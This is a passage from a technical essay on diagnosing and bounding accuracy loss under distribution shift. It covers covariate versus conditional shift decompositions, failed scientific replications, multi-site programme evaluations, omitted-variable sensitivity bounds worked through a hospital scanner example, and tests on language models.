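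With many variables, there are too many kinds of case to tabulate, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. They weight each source case by the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target case by the probability that it came from the source. A case gets a weight near zero if the classifier assigns a high probability to the setting it actually came from. Before scaling, no weight can exceed one, whereas a density ratio has no upper limit.

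Each part of the drop suggests a different remedy. Cai and colleagues tried these remedies on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. Most of its drop came in the step from the shared mix to the target, which suggests the training data lacked older people, and a model trained on more people of all ages reached 73%. In a second test, the training data included all ages but had too many young people. More of the drop came in the step from the source to the shared mix, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

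*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* offers newer estimators for settings that hardly overlap. They pair source cases with nearby target cases so as to keep the total distance small, a technique called optimal transport (the version used here adds a term that makes the pairing unique). The size of the covariate shift is the cost of this pairing, and the size of the conditional shift is the average difference in outcomes within the pairs. Both exist even if no kind of case occurs in both settings. Together they give an upper limit on the target error:

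target error ≤ source error + A × covariate shift + B × conditional shift

A reflects how sharply the model's output and the penalty for a wrong output can change with the input, and B reflects how sharply that penalty can change with the true label.

These estimators measure something slightly different from Cai and colleagues' middle step. Suppose that everyone in the source is 60, everyone in the target is 70, and pneumonia affects 10% of 60-year-olds and 20% of 70-year-olds in both places. The relation between age and illness hasn't changed, but every pair contains a 60-year-old and a 70-year-old, so the method gives a conditional shift of 10 percentage points. The limit on the error still holds, but a modeller would be wrong to read the 10 points as evidence of an unmodelled axis.

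### Finding the cause of the remainder

In another census test, Cai and colleagues left education out of the data, trained a model on people in West Virginia, and used it in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and the decomposition attributed a substantial part of the drop to conditional shift. When they added education to the data and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

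They knew which variable to add because they had removed it. A modeller who saw only the decomposition would know that people with the same recorded characteristics were harder to predict in Maryland, but would have to guess why. Similarly, the 6.7 points in the hospital example come from scanners, but a different laboratory test for pneumonia or a new illness could produce the same figure. The modeller can still test a guess. If the files record the scanner type, repeating the calculation with age and scanner type together reduces the conditional part to zero, because the model is equally accurate at both hospitals on patients of the same age scanned by the same type of machine.

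To find where the remainder is, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, train one model on the source and another on the target, both weighted to the shared mix. They then fit a small decision tree to show which cases the models disagree about. For models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, the largest disagreement was over college-educated people in business and education jobs. This group is a good one to collect more labels for, or to ask about with someone who knows Puerto Rico's job market. Liu and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis.

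These estimates need a lot of labels. With 100 labelled scans from the second hospital, the 95% interval around the 6.7 points would extend roughly 8 points either way, so the modeller couldn't rule out that age explains everything. With 500 scans it would extend about 3.5 points either way, which is enough to show that age doesn't explain everything, but not to separate the 2.2 points from the 3.0.

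### How large the remainder is in tabular data

Liu and colleagues applied the same decomposition in WhyShift, a collection of test settings built from three US census datasets, one dataset on taxi trips and one on road accidents. They trained more than 86,000 model configurations using 22 methods. They published one example for each of seven settings, chosen to cover a wide range of conditional shifts. The last column of the table shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target, on a scale from 0 to 1.

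| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy | Part due to conditional shift | Fit between source and target accuracy (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
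| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift by sampling Californians of different ages, because none of the natural shifts between places was mainly a change in the mix of cases. As the R² column shows, the models that did best in the source also tended to do best in the target when the mix of people changed, but source accuracy was a poor guide to which model to choose when outcomes changed among similar people.

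Accuracy fell by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of source and target. Conditional shift accounted for most of the drop in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, but 87% according to its results. It accounted for more than three fifths of the drop in 70% of the pairs.

The pairs behind these figures are not independent, since each setting has a single source and many targets, and they exclude every pair where the model still performed well. "Conditional" here means conditional on the columns in the table, so a census with more questions might have given smaller shares. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing columns are the main reason the shares are so large, since local economic and political conditions affect income but are not in census records. Even so, a modeller with a table of ordinary personal data and a large drop in accuracy should expect most of that drop to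 remain after reweighting.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect support for the decomposition. The study covered 7,650 pairs of US states on the three census tasks, using small networks whose input was each person's record, written as text and encoded by a language model. On the health insurance task, further training on 32 labelled people from the target state improved performance by an average of 1.2 points across all pairs, but by 5.4 points across the 500 pairs with the most conditional shift. That difference would be harder to explain if the decomposition were mislabelling ordinary differences in the mix of people as conditional shift, although models that have lost more accuracy also have more to regain.

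### Failed replications

The same question comes up when scientists repeat an experiment and get a different result. Researchers often attribute the difference to the participants, for example because the second group was older or had more women. In *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023) tested such explanations by reweighting the replication's participants to match the original's. They split the gap between the two results into chance (including journals' tendency to publish striking results), differences in the participants' measured characteristics, differences in how participants responded on measured intermediate steps such as mood, and a remainder. They found little evidence that the measured differences mattered much, though the reasons differed across their three main cases.

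In the clearest case, 82 Dutch students watched a video of a car crash. Those who then moved their eyes from side to side while thinking about it, as patients do in one therapy for trauma, correctly answered an average of 1.14 fewer of 15 questions about the crash than a control group. A replication with 120 students in California found a difference of only 0.09. The replicators pointed out that their students were more depressed. Over 13% had moderate or severe scores, compared with none of the Dutch students. But matching the two groups of students on depression, age, sex and initial reactions to the video hardly changed the gap between the two results, and chance couldn't account for it. The studies must differ in some property that nobody measured or in some detail of the procedure. Nationality is probably not the explanation, because another replication in the Netherlands also found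 little or no effect.

In the second case, American students who had watched a comedy clip valued future payments about $3 more highly than students who had watched a nature film, while in a British replication they valued them 6 cents less. The replicators suggested that the clip no longer cheered people up, partly because the comedian in it had since died, but matching the students on their reported moods did not close the gap. The remaining gap is too large to be chance if the original experiment would have been published whatever it found, but if publication required a statistically significant result, chance and selective publication could explain the whole gap.

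The third case was too noisy to support a conclusion. Asking people to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline made them better at choosing which Covid-19 news to share, but the effect was less than half as large in the replication. Even with 856 participants in one study and 1,583 in the other, chance could produce a difference of that size. The measured characteristics seemed to explain none of the difference. But when Jin and colleagues analysed true and false headlines separately, the characteristics appeared to explain about half of each gap. The two corrections ran in opposite directions, so they cancelled in the overall measure, and neither was statistically significant.

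A small explained share can therefore mean a missing axis, a lack of data, or two effects that offset each other. Only a missing axis is a reason to look for new variables. Three cases are too few to show how large the remainder usually is. *Beyond Reweighting* uses 680 studies to address that question.

### Differences between job-training sites

The explained share can be negative. Jin and colleagues construct an example in which extra reading helps mainly students who have taken calculus. Everyone in the original study has taken it, but in the replication mostly the older students have. The original study's students are younger, so reweighting the replication to match their ages gives less weight to the students the reading helps most, which widens the gap between the two studies' results.

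Something similar may have happened in real data on welfare-to-work programmes, which offered training and help finding a job. Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (*Is It Who You Are or Where You Are?*, 2023) reanalysed experiments from 59 sites in seven US states, with 69,399 participants. Overall, 62.9% of those offered a programme found work within two years, against 57.6% of the rest, but the effect varied considerably between sites. They reweighted every site to the same mix of participants on 23 characteristics, including past earnings, schooling and number of children. If differences between participants had caused the differences between sites, the sites' effects should have moved closer together. Instead, their estimated standard deviation rose from 5.5 to 6.0 percentage points, a 19% increase in the variance.

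The increase may be noise, since the 95% intervals for the two standard deviations, 4.8 to 7.5 points and 4.4 to 8.9, overlap heavily. In an earlier version of the analysis, Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2021) found that adjustment reduced the standard deviation slightly, from 6.0 to 5.7 points, and concluded that the characteristics explained just under 10% of the variance. In both versions, nearly all of the variation remains after adjustment. It must come from differences between the sites, such as how they ran the programme or the local job market, or from unrecorded characteristics of the participants.

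The adjustment is still useful. Before reweighting, Florida's Project Independence looked the least effective of the three experiments. Most of its participants, unlike those elsewhere, had recently applied for welfare and had some past earnings. Reweighting them to match the overall population raised the estimated effect considerably, but few of them resembled that population, so the new estimate relies heavily on a small number of people. Across all sites, reweighting reduced the median effective sample from 729 people to 181, and one site's fell to 18.

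The effect of job counselling in France varied similarly between sites. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments with few units* (2024) estimates the average gain in employment at about 2 percentage points and the standard deviation between sites at 8 to 9 points. Differences in how many people accepted the counselling may explain some of this variation, but not all of it. The rest could be due to differences in the job seekers or in the quality of the counsellors.

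### Medical models and the case of images

Splitting a drop into "mix" and "everything else" can also hide how many things have changed. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) calls a shift *compound* when several parts of the data-generating process change at once. For instance, a new scanner can change the images and, if some patients can get to it more easily than others, also change who is scanned.

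Schrouff and colleagues studied a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on cases from two US states and tested on cases from Colombia. The performance gap between the best- and worst-served age groups was 1 point in the US data and 13 points in the Colombian data. To find out what had changed, they drew a diagram of causes, in which age and sex affect which conditions people have, and all of these affect the photographs. They then compared each part of the diagram between the two countries, after matching patients on the causes of that part. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency. Among patients who also had the same condition, the photographs still differed. They found another compound shift when they tested a model that predicts long intensive care stays on cardiac units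 instead of general ones.

These tests show which parts changed, but not how much each contributed to the drop. With enough patients, even a trivial change is statistically significant. The results are still evidence against using a remedy that assumes a single kind of shift.

They also bear on the common view that conditional shift is mostly a problem for tables, not images. The argument is that if people label images consistently, as when people in any country call a photographed dog a dog, the images can change but the relation between image and label can't. Liu and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues each put forward a version of this argument, but neither team tested it, since all their data were tables.

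The argument is sound when the image determines the label, but a photograph of a rash often doesn't determine the diagnosis. When conditions that look alike become more or less common, the most likely diagnosis for the same photograph can change, as it did for a feverish patient in a flu epidemic. The hospital's scans have the same problem if the label comes from a later test rather than the image.

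Cai and colleagues ran a more direct test on a model that classifies satellite images by land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the target images from 2016 or later, with a different mix of regions. Since raw images hardly ever overlap, they compared the network's features. For an ordinary network, the change in the mix of features accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, as the argument predicts. They then trained a network to produce features that look the same in both periods. This reduced the part of the drop due to the mix but greatly increased the part due to conditional shift, and the network was no more accurate on the new images than the ordinary one. The images and labels were the same in both tests, so whether the drop was attributed to a shift in the inputs or in the outcomes depended on which features the researchers used to describe the images.

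## Bounding the effect of axes nobody measured

Without labels from the second hospital, nobody can calculate the 9.4-point drop or split it into parts. The modeller has only the reweighted estimate of 90.2%, which unlabelled data can't confirm. They can still report a range by assuming a limit on how strong the unmodelled axes are, then calculating the largest residual bias that axes within that limit could cause. The limit is a *sensitivity parameter*, which the modeller chooses rather than estimates from data.

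*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) uses a method of this kind to evaluate and train language models. It adapts a bound that *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) derived for treatment effects and similar averages.

### Two errors for each scan

The bound starts from an exact identity. Reweighting on age alone makes two errors about most scans. It gives the scan the wrong weight, because the correct weight also depends on the scanner. It also uses the model's average accuracy for the patient's age, although the model is more accurate on some scanners than on others. For example, older patients' portable scans make up 2% of the source and 30% of the target, so each should have a weight of 15, but reweighting on age gives it a weight of 3. The model reads 70% of these scans correctly, but its average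 for older patients at the source is 88%.

| Kind of scan | Share of source | Correct weight minus age weight | Accuracy minus average for that age | Share × both errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, fixed scanner | 72% | −0.22 | +1.5 points | −0.24 points |
| Under 65, portable scanner | 8% | +2.00 | −13.5 points | −2.16 points |
| 65 and over, fixed scanner | 18% | −1.33 | +2.0 points | −0.48 points |
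| 65 and over, portable scanner | 2% | +12.00 | −18.0 points | −4.32 points |
| **Total** | | | | **−7.20 points** |

The total is the residual bias. More than half of it comes from the last kind of scan, which makes up only 2% of the source data.

To see why this always works, let w be the correct weight for a case and w_g its weight on the known axes alone. Let m be the model's mean performance on cases of that exact kind, and m_g its mean performance on source cases with the same known axes. The true target performance is the source average of w × m. Writing w as w_g + (w − w_g) and m as m_g + (m − m_g) gives four terms. The average of w_g × m_g is the reweighted estimate. Two of the other terms contain only one of the errors, and they are zero because each error averages to zero within an age group. That leaves

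truth − estimate = source average of (w − w_g) × (m − m_g)

### The omitted-variable bound

The average product of two errors can't exceed the product of their typical sizes, where "typical size" means the square root of the average square. In the hospital example, the typical weight error is 1.89 and the typical accuracy error is 4.8 points, so the bias can't exceed 9.1 points. Chernozhukov and colleagues split each typical size into a part that the modeller can estimate and a part that they can't:

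|truth − estimate| = |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

This becomes an upper bound when the modeller replaces ρ, C_Y and C_D with the largest values they consider plausible.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the hospital example | Can the modeller estimate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical gap between a scan's score (1 if the model is right, 0 if wrong) and the average for the patient's age | 0.264 | Yes |
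| ν | Typical size of the age weights | 1.414 | Yes |
| C_Y | Typical accuracy error divided by σ | 0.183 | No |
| C_D | Typical weight error divided by ν | 1.333 | No |
| ρ | Correlation between the weight errors and the accuracy errors | −0.79 | No |

The modeller gets σ from the source labels. The variance of the scores is 0.935 × 0.065 among younger patients and 0.88 × 0.12 among older ones. Weighting these by the source's age shares gives 0.0697, whose square root is 0.264. The modeller needs only the ages to get ν. The weights of 0.5 and 3 have a mean square of 2, as we saw when calculating the effective sample size.

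C_Y squared is the share of the leftover variation in scores that the unmodelled axes would explain. Scanner type explains only 3.4% of it. An axis can explain this little and still move average accuracy by many points, because whether the model gets a particular scan right is hard to predict even from the patient's age and the scanner together.

C_D squared is the proportion by which the mean square of the weights would rise if the modeller could weight on everything relevant. Adding scanner type to age raises the mean square from 2 to 5.56, an increase of 178%, so C_D can exceed one. Equivalently, 1,000 source scans give about as much information as 500 after weighting on age, and would give about as much as 180 after also weighting on scanner type.

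The correlation ρ measures whether the two kinds of error occur together. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which a hidden variable U determines the treatment completely, as U², and also explains everything about the outcome that the treatment doesn't. Omitting U still causes no bias, because U and U² are uncorrelated when U follows a standard bell curve. A modeller who knows nothing about ρ can set it to 1, the worst case. For the hospital, this bounds the bias at 9.1 points and gives a range of 81.1% to 99.3%, which contains the true 83.0%. With the actual correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 7.2 points, the exact bias.

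Lin and colleagues define ρ as a *squared* correlation, which appears to be a misprint. In Chernozhukov and colleagues' theorem, ρ is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. The hospital's numbers confirm this, because squaring 0.79 to get 0.62 would reduce the bound to 5.7 points, less than the actual bias.

The bound covers only the error from unmeasured axes, so the modeller must add sampling error separately. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* recommends extending each end of the ordinary confidence interval by the bound. With 1,000 labelled scans, the hospital's interval of 87.4% to 93.0% would become 78.3% to 100%.

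### Benchmarking against a measured axis

*Benchmarking* helps people choose a value for C_Y by comparing an unmeasured property with a measured one, such as age. The modeller pretends that the measured axis is missing, calculates how strong it would have been as an omitted variable, and uses the result as a reference point. The comparison is useful because people are more likely to have an opinion about whether an unmeasured property could matter as much as age than about whether C_Y is 0.08 or 0.18.

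*Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* gives a clinical trial example in which a variable's strength is the share of the leftover variation in treatment effects that it explains, multiplied by the share of the leftover difference between trial and target that it explains. Suppose this product must reach 0.04 to reverse the sign of the estimated effect, and age, the strongest measured variable, has a product of 0.02. An unmeasured variable would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the sign.

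We can do the same for the hospital. Without age, the modeller would use the source's overall accuracy of 92.4% for everybody. Age explains 0.69% of the variation in scores around that average, so its C_Y is 0.083. Including it raises the mean square of the weights from 1 to 2, so its C_D is 1. If the unmodelled axes are as strong as age, the bound is 0.083 × 1 × 0.264 × 1.414 = 3.1 points.

The range runs from 87.1% to 93.3%, but the true accuracy is 4 points below its lower end. Scanner type affects the scores 2.2 times as much as age does and the weights 1.3 times as much, so the correct bound is about three times the benchmark. The modeller cannot discover this from the source scores and the two hospitals' ages. Adding sampling error for 1,000 scans lowers the bottom of the range to 84.3%, which is still above the true accuracy.

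In a simulation in the same paper on randomized trials, the range never contained the true effect when the limit was set below the real strength, and always contained it once the limit was high enough. When the researchers widened the range to allow for sampling error, it contained the true effect even with a limit of zero, but only because the sampling error was large, as with the interval from 100 scans earlier.

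Chernozhukov and colleagues applied benchmarking to US retirement saving. In 1991, workers whose employers offered a 401(k) savings plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than other workers. Adjusting for income, age, education and other measured properties reduced the difference to about $9,000. But employers also differ in unmeasured ways, such as whether they add their own money to what workers save.

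Chernozhukov and colleagues assumed that employers' unmeasured characteristics explained at most 4% of the leftover variation in assets and 3% of the leftover variation in eligibility. Under that assumption, the bias was at most $4,196 and the effect was at least $4,808 before sampling error. An omitted variable as strong as income could have overturned the result. They consider such a variable implausible because people choose jobs largely for the pay, and they suggest a quarter of income's strength as a more realistic limit, which leaves the effect positive. The conclusion therefore depends on an argument about how people choose jobs as well as on the measured strength of income.

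They also benchmarked ρ and found no measured variable with a correlation above one half, so they repeated the analysis with that limit, which halved the largest possible bias. This limit would be risky in the hospital example. Even a modeller who knew the scanner's true C_Y and C_D would get a bound of only 4.6 points after assuming a correlation of one half, and the range would stop at 85.6% and again exclude the true value.

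### Asking how strong an axis would have to be

A modeller can also work backwards from the result that would change a decision. Suppose the second hospital will use the model only if it is at least 85% accurate. The estimate is 90.2%, so the bias would have to reach 5.2 points to change the hospital's decision. In the worst case for ρ, this requires a C_Y × C_D of at least 0.139, or 1.7 times the value for age. The modeller can then ask a radiographer whether any unmeasured difference between the hospitals could have that large an effect, without first having to guess its strength.

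Chernozhukov and colleagues summarise this with a *robustness value*. An omitted variable can't change the conclusion if it explains less than this percentage of both the leftover variation in the outcome and the variation in the correct weights. The robustness value was 5.4% for the 401(k) plans, after allowing for sampling error, and is about 13% for the hospital's 85% threshold.

Scanner type explains 3.4% of the leftover variation in scores but 64% of the mean square of the correct weights. The robustness value of 13% falls between these figures, so it doesn't settle whether scanner type could matter. A single percentage works best for variables that affect both measures similarly. Scanner type affects them differently because one scanner changes accuracy modestly but becomes five times as common.

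If the modeller suspects a particular axis, a more useful bound is often its largest plausible effect on accuracy multiplied by its largest plausible change in share. This gave the earlier bound of 8 points for the scanners. A radiographer could estimate the effect, and the modeller could check the change in share by phoning the second hospital.

### Limiting how much outcomes can change

Another approach limits the combined effect of the unmodelled axes on the outcomes, without modelling each axis. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (Asiaee, Pal and colleagues, 2026) applies this to clinical trials. It assumes that, among people who are alike on the measured variables and receive the same treatment, each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common in the target as in the trial. If Λ is 1, there is no conditional shift, and if Λ is 2, an outcome's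 frequency can at most double or halve.

For the hospital, the outcome is whether the model reads the scan correctly. With a Λ of 2, the ranges are as follows.

| Age group | Error rate in source | Highest error rate in target | Lowest error rate in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 6.5% | 13.0% | 3.25% |
| 65 and over | 12.0% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| **At the target's ages** | **9.8%** | **19.6%** | **4.9%** |

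Accuracy therefore lies between 80.4% and 95.1%. The frequency of correct readings has to stay within the same factor, but it hardly changes here, so the limit on errors determines the range. For a model this accurate, the method amounts to doubling and halving the reweighted error rate.

The actual error rate rises by a factor of 1.92 among younger patients and 1.67 among older ones, so a Λ of 2 is just large enough to cover both. With a Λ of 1.5, the range would stop at 85.3% and exclude the actual value. The hospital's threshold of 85% corresponds to a Λ of 1.53. Asiaee and colleagues call such a value the *tipping point*, which in their work is the smallest Λ at which the treatment might have no effect.

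The bounds take a little more work to calculate when an outcome has more than two values. Suppose radiologists give the model's reports marks of 60, 70, 80 and 90, each equally often, for an average of 75. With a Λ of 2, each mark's share can fall from 25% to 12.5% or rise to 50%. The average is lowest when every mark gets its minimum of 12.5% and the remaining half of the total goes to the lowest marks first. That raises the share of 60 to its 50% limit and leaves 12.5% to add to 70, so the average falls to 68.75. Filling the highest marks first instead gives the highest average, 81.25. Asiaee and colleagues prove that filling the most extreme outcomes first gives *sharp* bounds, meaning that no narrower range is guaranteed to contain the true average without further information.

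Their simulations show the same problem with larger samples that the hospital had. As the trial grew from 200 people to 5,000, the share of ordinary 95% intervals that contained the true effect fell from about 50% to under 10%. In the comparison with a Λ of 2, their range always contained the true effect. It was more than three times as wide as the ordinary interval, but less than a fifth as wide as a range based only on the lowest and highest possible outcomes. Their ranges don't yet include sampling error.

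An advantage of this approach is that the reason for the change doesn't matter, so a badly calibrated scanner counts just as much as a change in the mix of scanners. The omitted-variable bound covers calibration only if the modeller counts it among the omitted variables. If calibration problems reduced the second hospital's accuracy to 80.0%, as in the earlier variation on the example, that figure would fall just outside the range for a Λ of 2.

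Chernozhukov and colleagues criticise related methods that limit how much a hidden variable can change anyone's odds of receiving the treatment. The limit must hold for the most extreme case, even though the bias depends only on averages. Suppose a rare type of scanner takes 0.01% of scans at the source and 0.2% at the target in every age group. A limit on changes in frequency would have to allow a factor of 20, even though this scanner raises the mean square of the weights by less than 4% and can hardly affect average accuracy. The objection is weaker against Asiaee and colleagues' method when the outcome is either right or wrong, because the scanner would barely change the error rate within an age group.

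A belief about the worst case can still help someone choose C_D. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that if frequencies change by a factor of at most Λ, then C_D² is at most (Λ − 1)² / Λ for the effect of a treatment on the people who received it. The same limit holds for the hospital's weights. Portable scans become five times as common at each age, so Λ is 5 and the limit is 3.2, while the actual value of C_D² is 1.78.

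A modeller can benchmark this bound too, but the same description of a benchmark can give a different range. Asiaee and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes of two measured groups, such as younger and older participants, as a rough guide to Λ. At the first hospital, older patients' error rate is 1.85 times that of younger ones. Setting Λ to 1.85 gives a range of 81.9% to 94.7%, which contains the true accuracy. When we assumed an omitted variable "as strong as age" in the omitted-variable bound, the lower end was 87.1%. The error-rate benchmark gives a lower figure because it treats the target's patients as if they could all differ from the source's as much as old from young. The omitted-variable benchmark uses the actual change in ages, a rise of only 40 percentage points in the share of older patients. A modeller who reports a benchmark therefore has to say how they calculated it.

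### Tests on language models

Lin and colleagues' omitted variables include information outside the text, such as who wrote a comment, and information lost when the software converts the words into a list of numbers.

Their first experiment used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, and two sets of mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The targets came from MATH-Perturb, which alters MATH problems. Its simple version changes surface details such as the numbers, while its hard version changes the reasoning required. The MATH-Perturb paper raises the suspicion that models did well on MATH partly because they had memorised it, and Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1 to have seen MATH in training but not the altered problems.

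They compared GPT-4.1's true performance on the altered problems with a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines reweighting with a second model that predicts how well GPT-4.1 will do on each problem. In large samples, the estimate is correct if either part is correct, provided that no relevant variable is missing. It was too optimistic for both versions of the problems, and the error was larger for the hard version. Raising the assumed strength of the omitted variables lowered the worst-case estimate until it matched the true performance.

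Lin and colleagues use that match to measure how strong the omitted variables were. It isn't evidence that the bound would have predicted the result, because anyone with one adjustable number can make an optimistic estimate low enough. The calculation amounts to dividing the remaining error by σ × ν. For the hospital, once it has labels, this gives 0.072 / 0.373 = 0.19 for |ρ| × C_Y × C_D. A modeller could start from that figure for a third hospital, if there is reason to think that hospital differs from the first in similar ways.

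Lin and colleagues repeated the measurement with six ways of turning the problems into numbers: two dictionaries that sort words into categories, three older language models, and GPT-4.1 itself. With all six, the omitted variables were stronger on the hard version. The six gave similar results on the simple version, which suggests that even basic methods could detect the surface changes. On the hard version, GPT-4.1 had the lowest upper limit and the narrowest range. Its ν was also much larger than that of most of the others, whose ν² was close to 1, meaning that they barely distinguished the original problems from the altered ones.

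Lin and colleagues conclude that this comparison can show whether a model has learned a concept, such as the logic that separates the two sets. I'm inclined to read it more cautiously, since either a smaller remaining error or a larger ν can lower the measured strength.

 

One of the dictionaries, Empath, gave a large negative estimate of ν², although ν² is a mean square and cannot be negative. Lin and colleagues treat this as a possible sign that overlap had failed badly.

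A lack of overlap may also be a problem for memorisation, the explanation that prompted the experiment. If GPT-4.1 had seen every problem in MATH during training and none of the altered ones, the two sets would not overlap on the axis "seen in training". The correct weights would then not exist and C_D would have no finite value, so the measured strength could not be the strength of memorisation.

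The other experiments trained models to do well in the worst case the bound allows, instead of only evaluating a finished model. The assumed strength acts as a penalty during training. When it is zero, the method is the same as ordinary doubly robust training, and higher values make the method more cautious.

| Dataset | Task | Source | Target | What the model couldn't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
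| Amazon | Predict a score constructed from a review's wording | Musical instruments | Office products | Features that the researchers withheld |
| EmoBank | Predict how positive readers find a sentence | Sentences meant to be positive | Sentences meant to be negative | What the writer intended |
| Hate Speech | Classify comments as hate speech or not | Reddit | Gab, another social network | Possibly, why people chose each site |

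The Amazon test is the only one of the three in which the researchers knew the true strength. They built the score from the ten text features that best predicted how many customers found a review helpful. In each of 100 runs, they hid a random selection of those features from the model. The advantage of training against the bound over ordinary doubly robust training grew as the hidden features became stronger. This is good evidence that the method works when the user supplies the right strength, but real users don't know what that strength is.

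For the two real datasets, Lin and colleagues tried eleven strengths. They chose the range by benchmarking, using a richer numerical description of the text as a proxy for the full set of variables. On both datasets, performance on the target improved as the assumed strength rose, then declined. The gain peaked at a strength of about 0.8 for EmoBank and 0.06 for Hate Speech, so a setting that suits one dataset can be more than ten times too high or too low for the other.

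Lin and colleagues infer that the omitted variables were strong in EmoBank and weak in Hate Speech. This fits what they know about the data, since the writer's intention defined the two EmoBank groups, while the Reddit comments came from forums whose users probably resemble Gab's. But the best penalty for training may not equal the true strength of the omitted variables. They also used target labels to find the peaks, and a modeller who needs the bound won't have those labels. Their models were simple and linear, so the peaks are weak evidence about the right setting for a large language model.

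### Whether a guessed limit is worth having

The obvious objection is that the user can get almost any answer by choosing the parameters. The hospital's results illustrate this.

| Assumption | Range for the true accuracy | Contains 83.0%? |
|---|---|---|
| No unmodelled axes | 90.2% only | No |
| Omitted variable as strong as age | 87.1% to 93.3% | No |
| True C_Y and C_D, correlation of at most 0.5 | 85.6% to 94.8% | No |
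| Error rates change by a factor of at most 1.85 | 81.9% to 94.7% | Yes |
| True C_Y and C_D, any correlation | 81.1% to 99.3% | Yes |
| Error rates change by a factor of at most 2 | 80.4% to 95.1% | Yes |
| True C_D, no limit on C_Y or the correlation | 40.4% to 100% | Yes |
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | Yes |

A supplier who wants to sell the model could defend the second row and a sceptic the seventh, and the unlabelled data would not show which of them was closer to the truth.

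The usual reply is that the first row is also a guess. A modeller who reports only 90.2% has assumed that every unmodelled axis has zero strength, usually without saying so. Zero is a poor guess in many settings, given that conditional shift accounted for most of the large drops in Liu and colleagues' census and transport data. This is a good argument against reporting the single figure, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the other rows. A range that is too narrow may do more harm than a single figure, because readers will assume it already allows for what the modeller doesn't know.

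Another option is to give no corrected figure. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) recommends this for companies that use language models to simulate survey respondents. Its procedure corrects the simulated answers only if the company knows whom it invited to a real survey, who responded and what they said, and can defend the assumption that people who didn't respond would have answered like similar people who did. Otherwise it reports that no correction is available. In simulations where the decision to respond depended on the answer itself, the paper's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

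Refusing to correct avoids false precision, but someone still has to judge whether the assumption is credible, and the missing answers can't show whether it is. Refusing also gives no guidance to a hospital that must decide about the model. The tipping point is more useful here because it separates the calculation from the guess. The modeller can report that accuracy would fall below 85% if error rates among patients of the same age rose by slightly more than half. A radiographer who knows how much harder portable scans are to read can judge whether such a rise is likely, though records of how much error rates have differed between other hospitals would be better evidence.

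## Predicting the unmeasured shift from the measured one

Records of that kind exist for psychology experiments, because dozens of laboratories have sometimes run the same experiment on different people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler analysed them in *Beyond Reweighting* (preprint December 2024, journal publication November 2025). They propose that the size of the measured shift can indicate the size of the unmeasured one, because groups of people who differ a lot in their recorded characteristics probably also differ a lot in unrecorded ones. The modeller could then calculate a limit on the conditional shift from data that both sites already have, instead of guessing a sensitivity parameter.

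### Putting both shifts in the same units

This can be consistent with the evidence that conditional shift causes most large drops in accuracy, because a shift's effect on accuracy depends on more than its size. In the hospital example, reweighting on age moves the estimate by only 2.2 points, mainly because age has little effect on the model's accuracy. If the model had been 30 points worse on older patients, the same change in ages would have moved the estimate by 12 points. So although the residual bias is 7.2 points, more than three times the 2.2, the unmeasured shift isn't necessarily larger than the measured one.

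*Beyond Reweighting* removes this dependence by measuring both shifts in standard deviations. For the measured shift, it takes the change in each recorded property's average, divides it by that property's standard deviation in the source, and combines the results for all L properties:

measured shift = √[ (1/L) Σ (target mean − source mean)² / source variance ]

This assumes that the properties are uncorrelated, so the modeller has to transform correlated ones first. The unmeasured shift is the residual bias divided by the standard deviation of what the known axes leave unexplained:

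unmeasured shift = (truth − estimate) / sd(score − average score for cases with the same known axes)

In the hospital example, the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, an increase of 0.4. The standard deviation of a property that 20% of people have is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the measured shift is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1.0. The residual bias is −7.2 points and the unexplained standard deviation (the σ of the omitted-variable bound) is 26.4 points, so the unmeasured shift is −7.2 / 26.4 = −0.27. In standard deviations, the change in ages is more than three times the size of the unmeasured shift.

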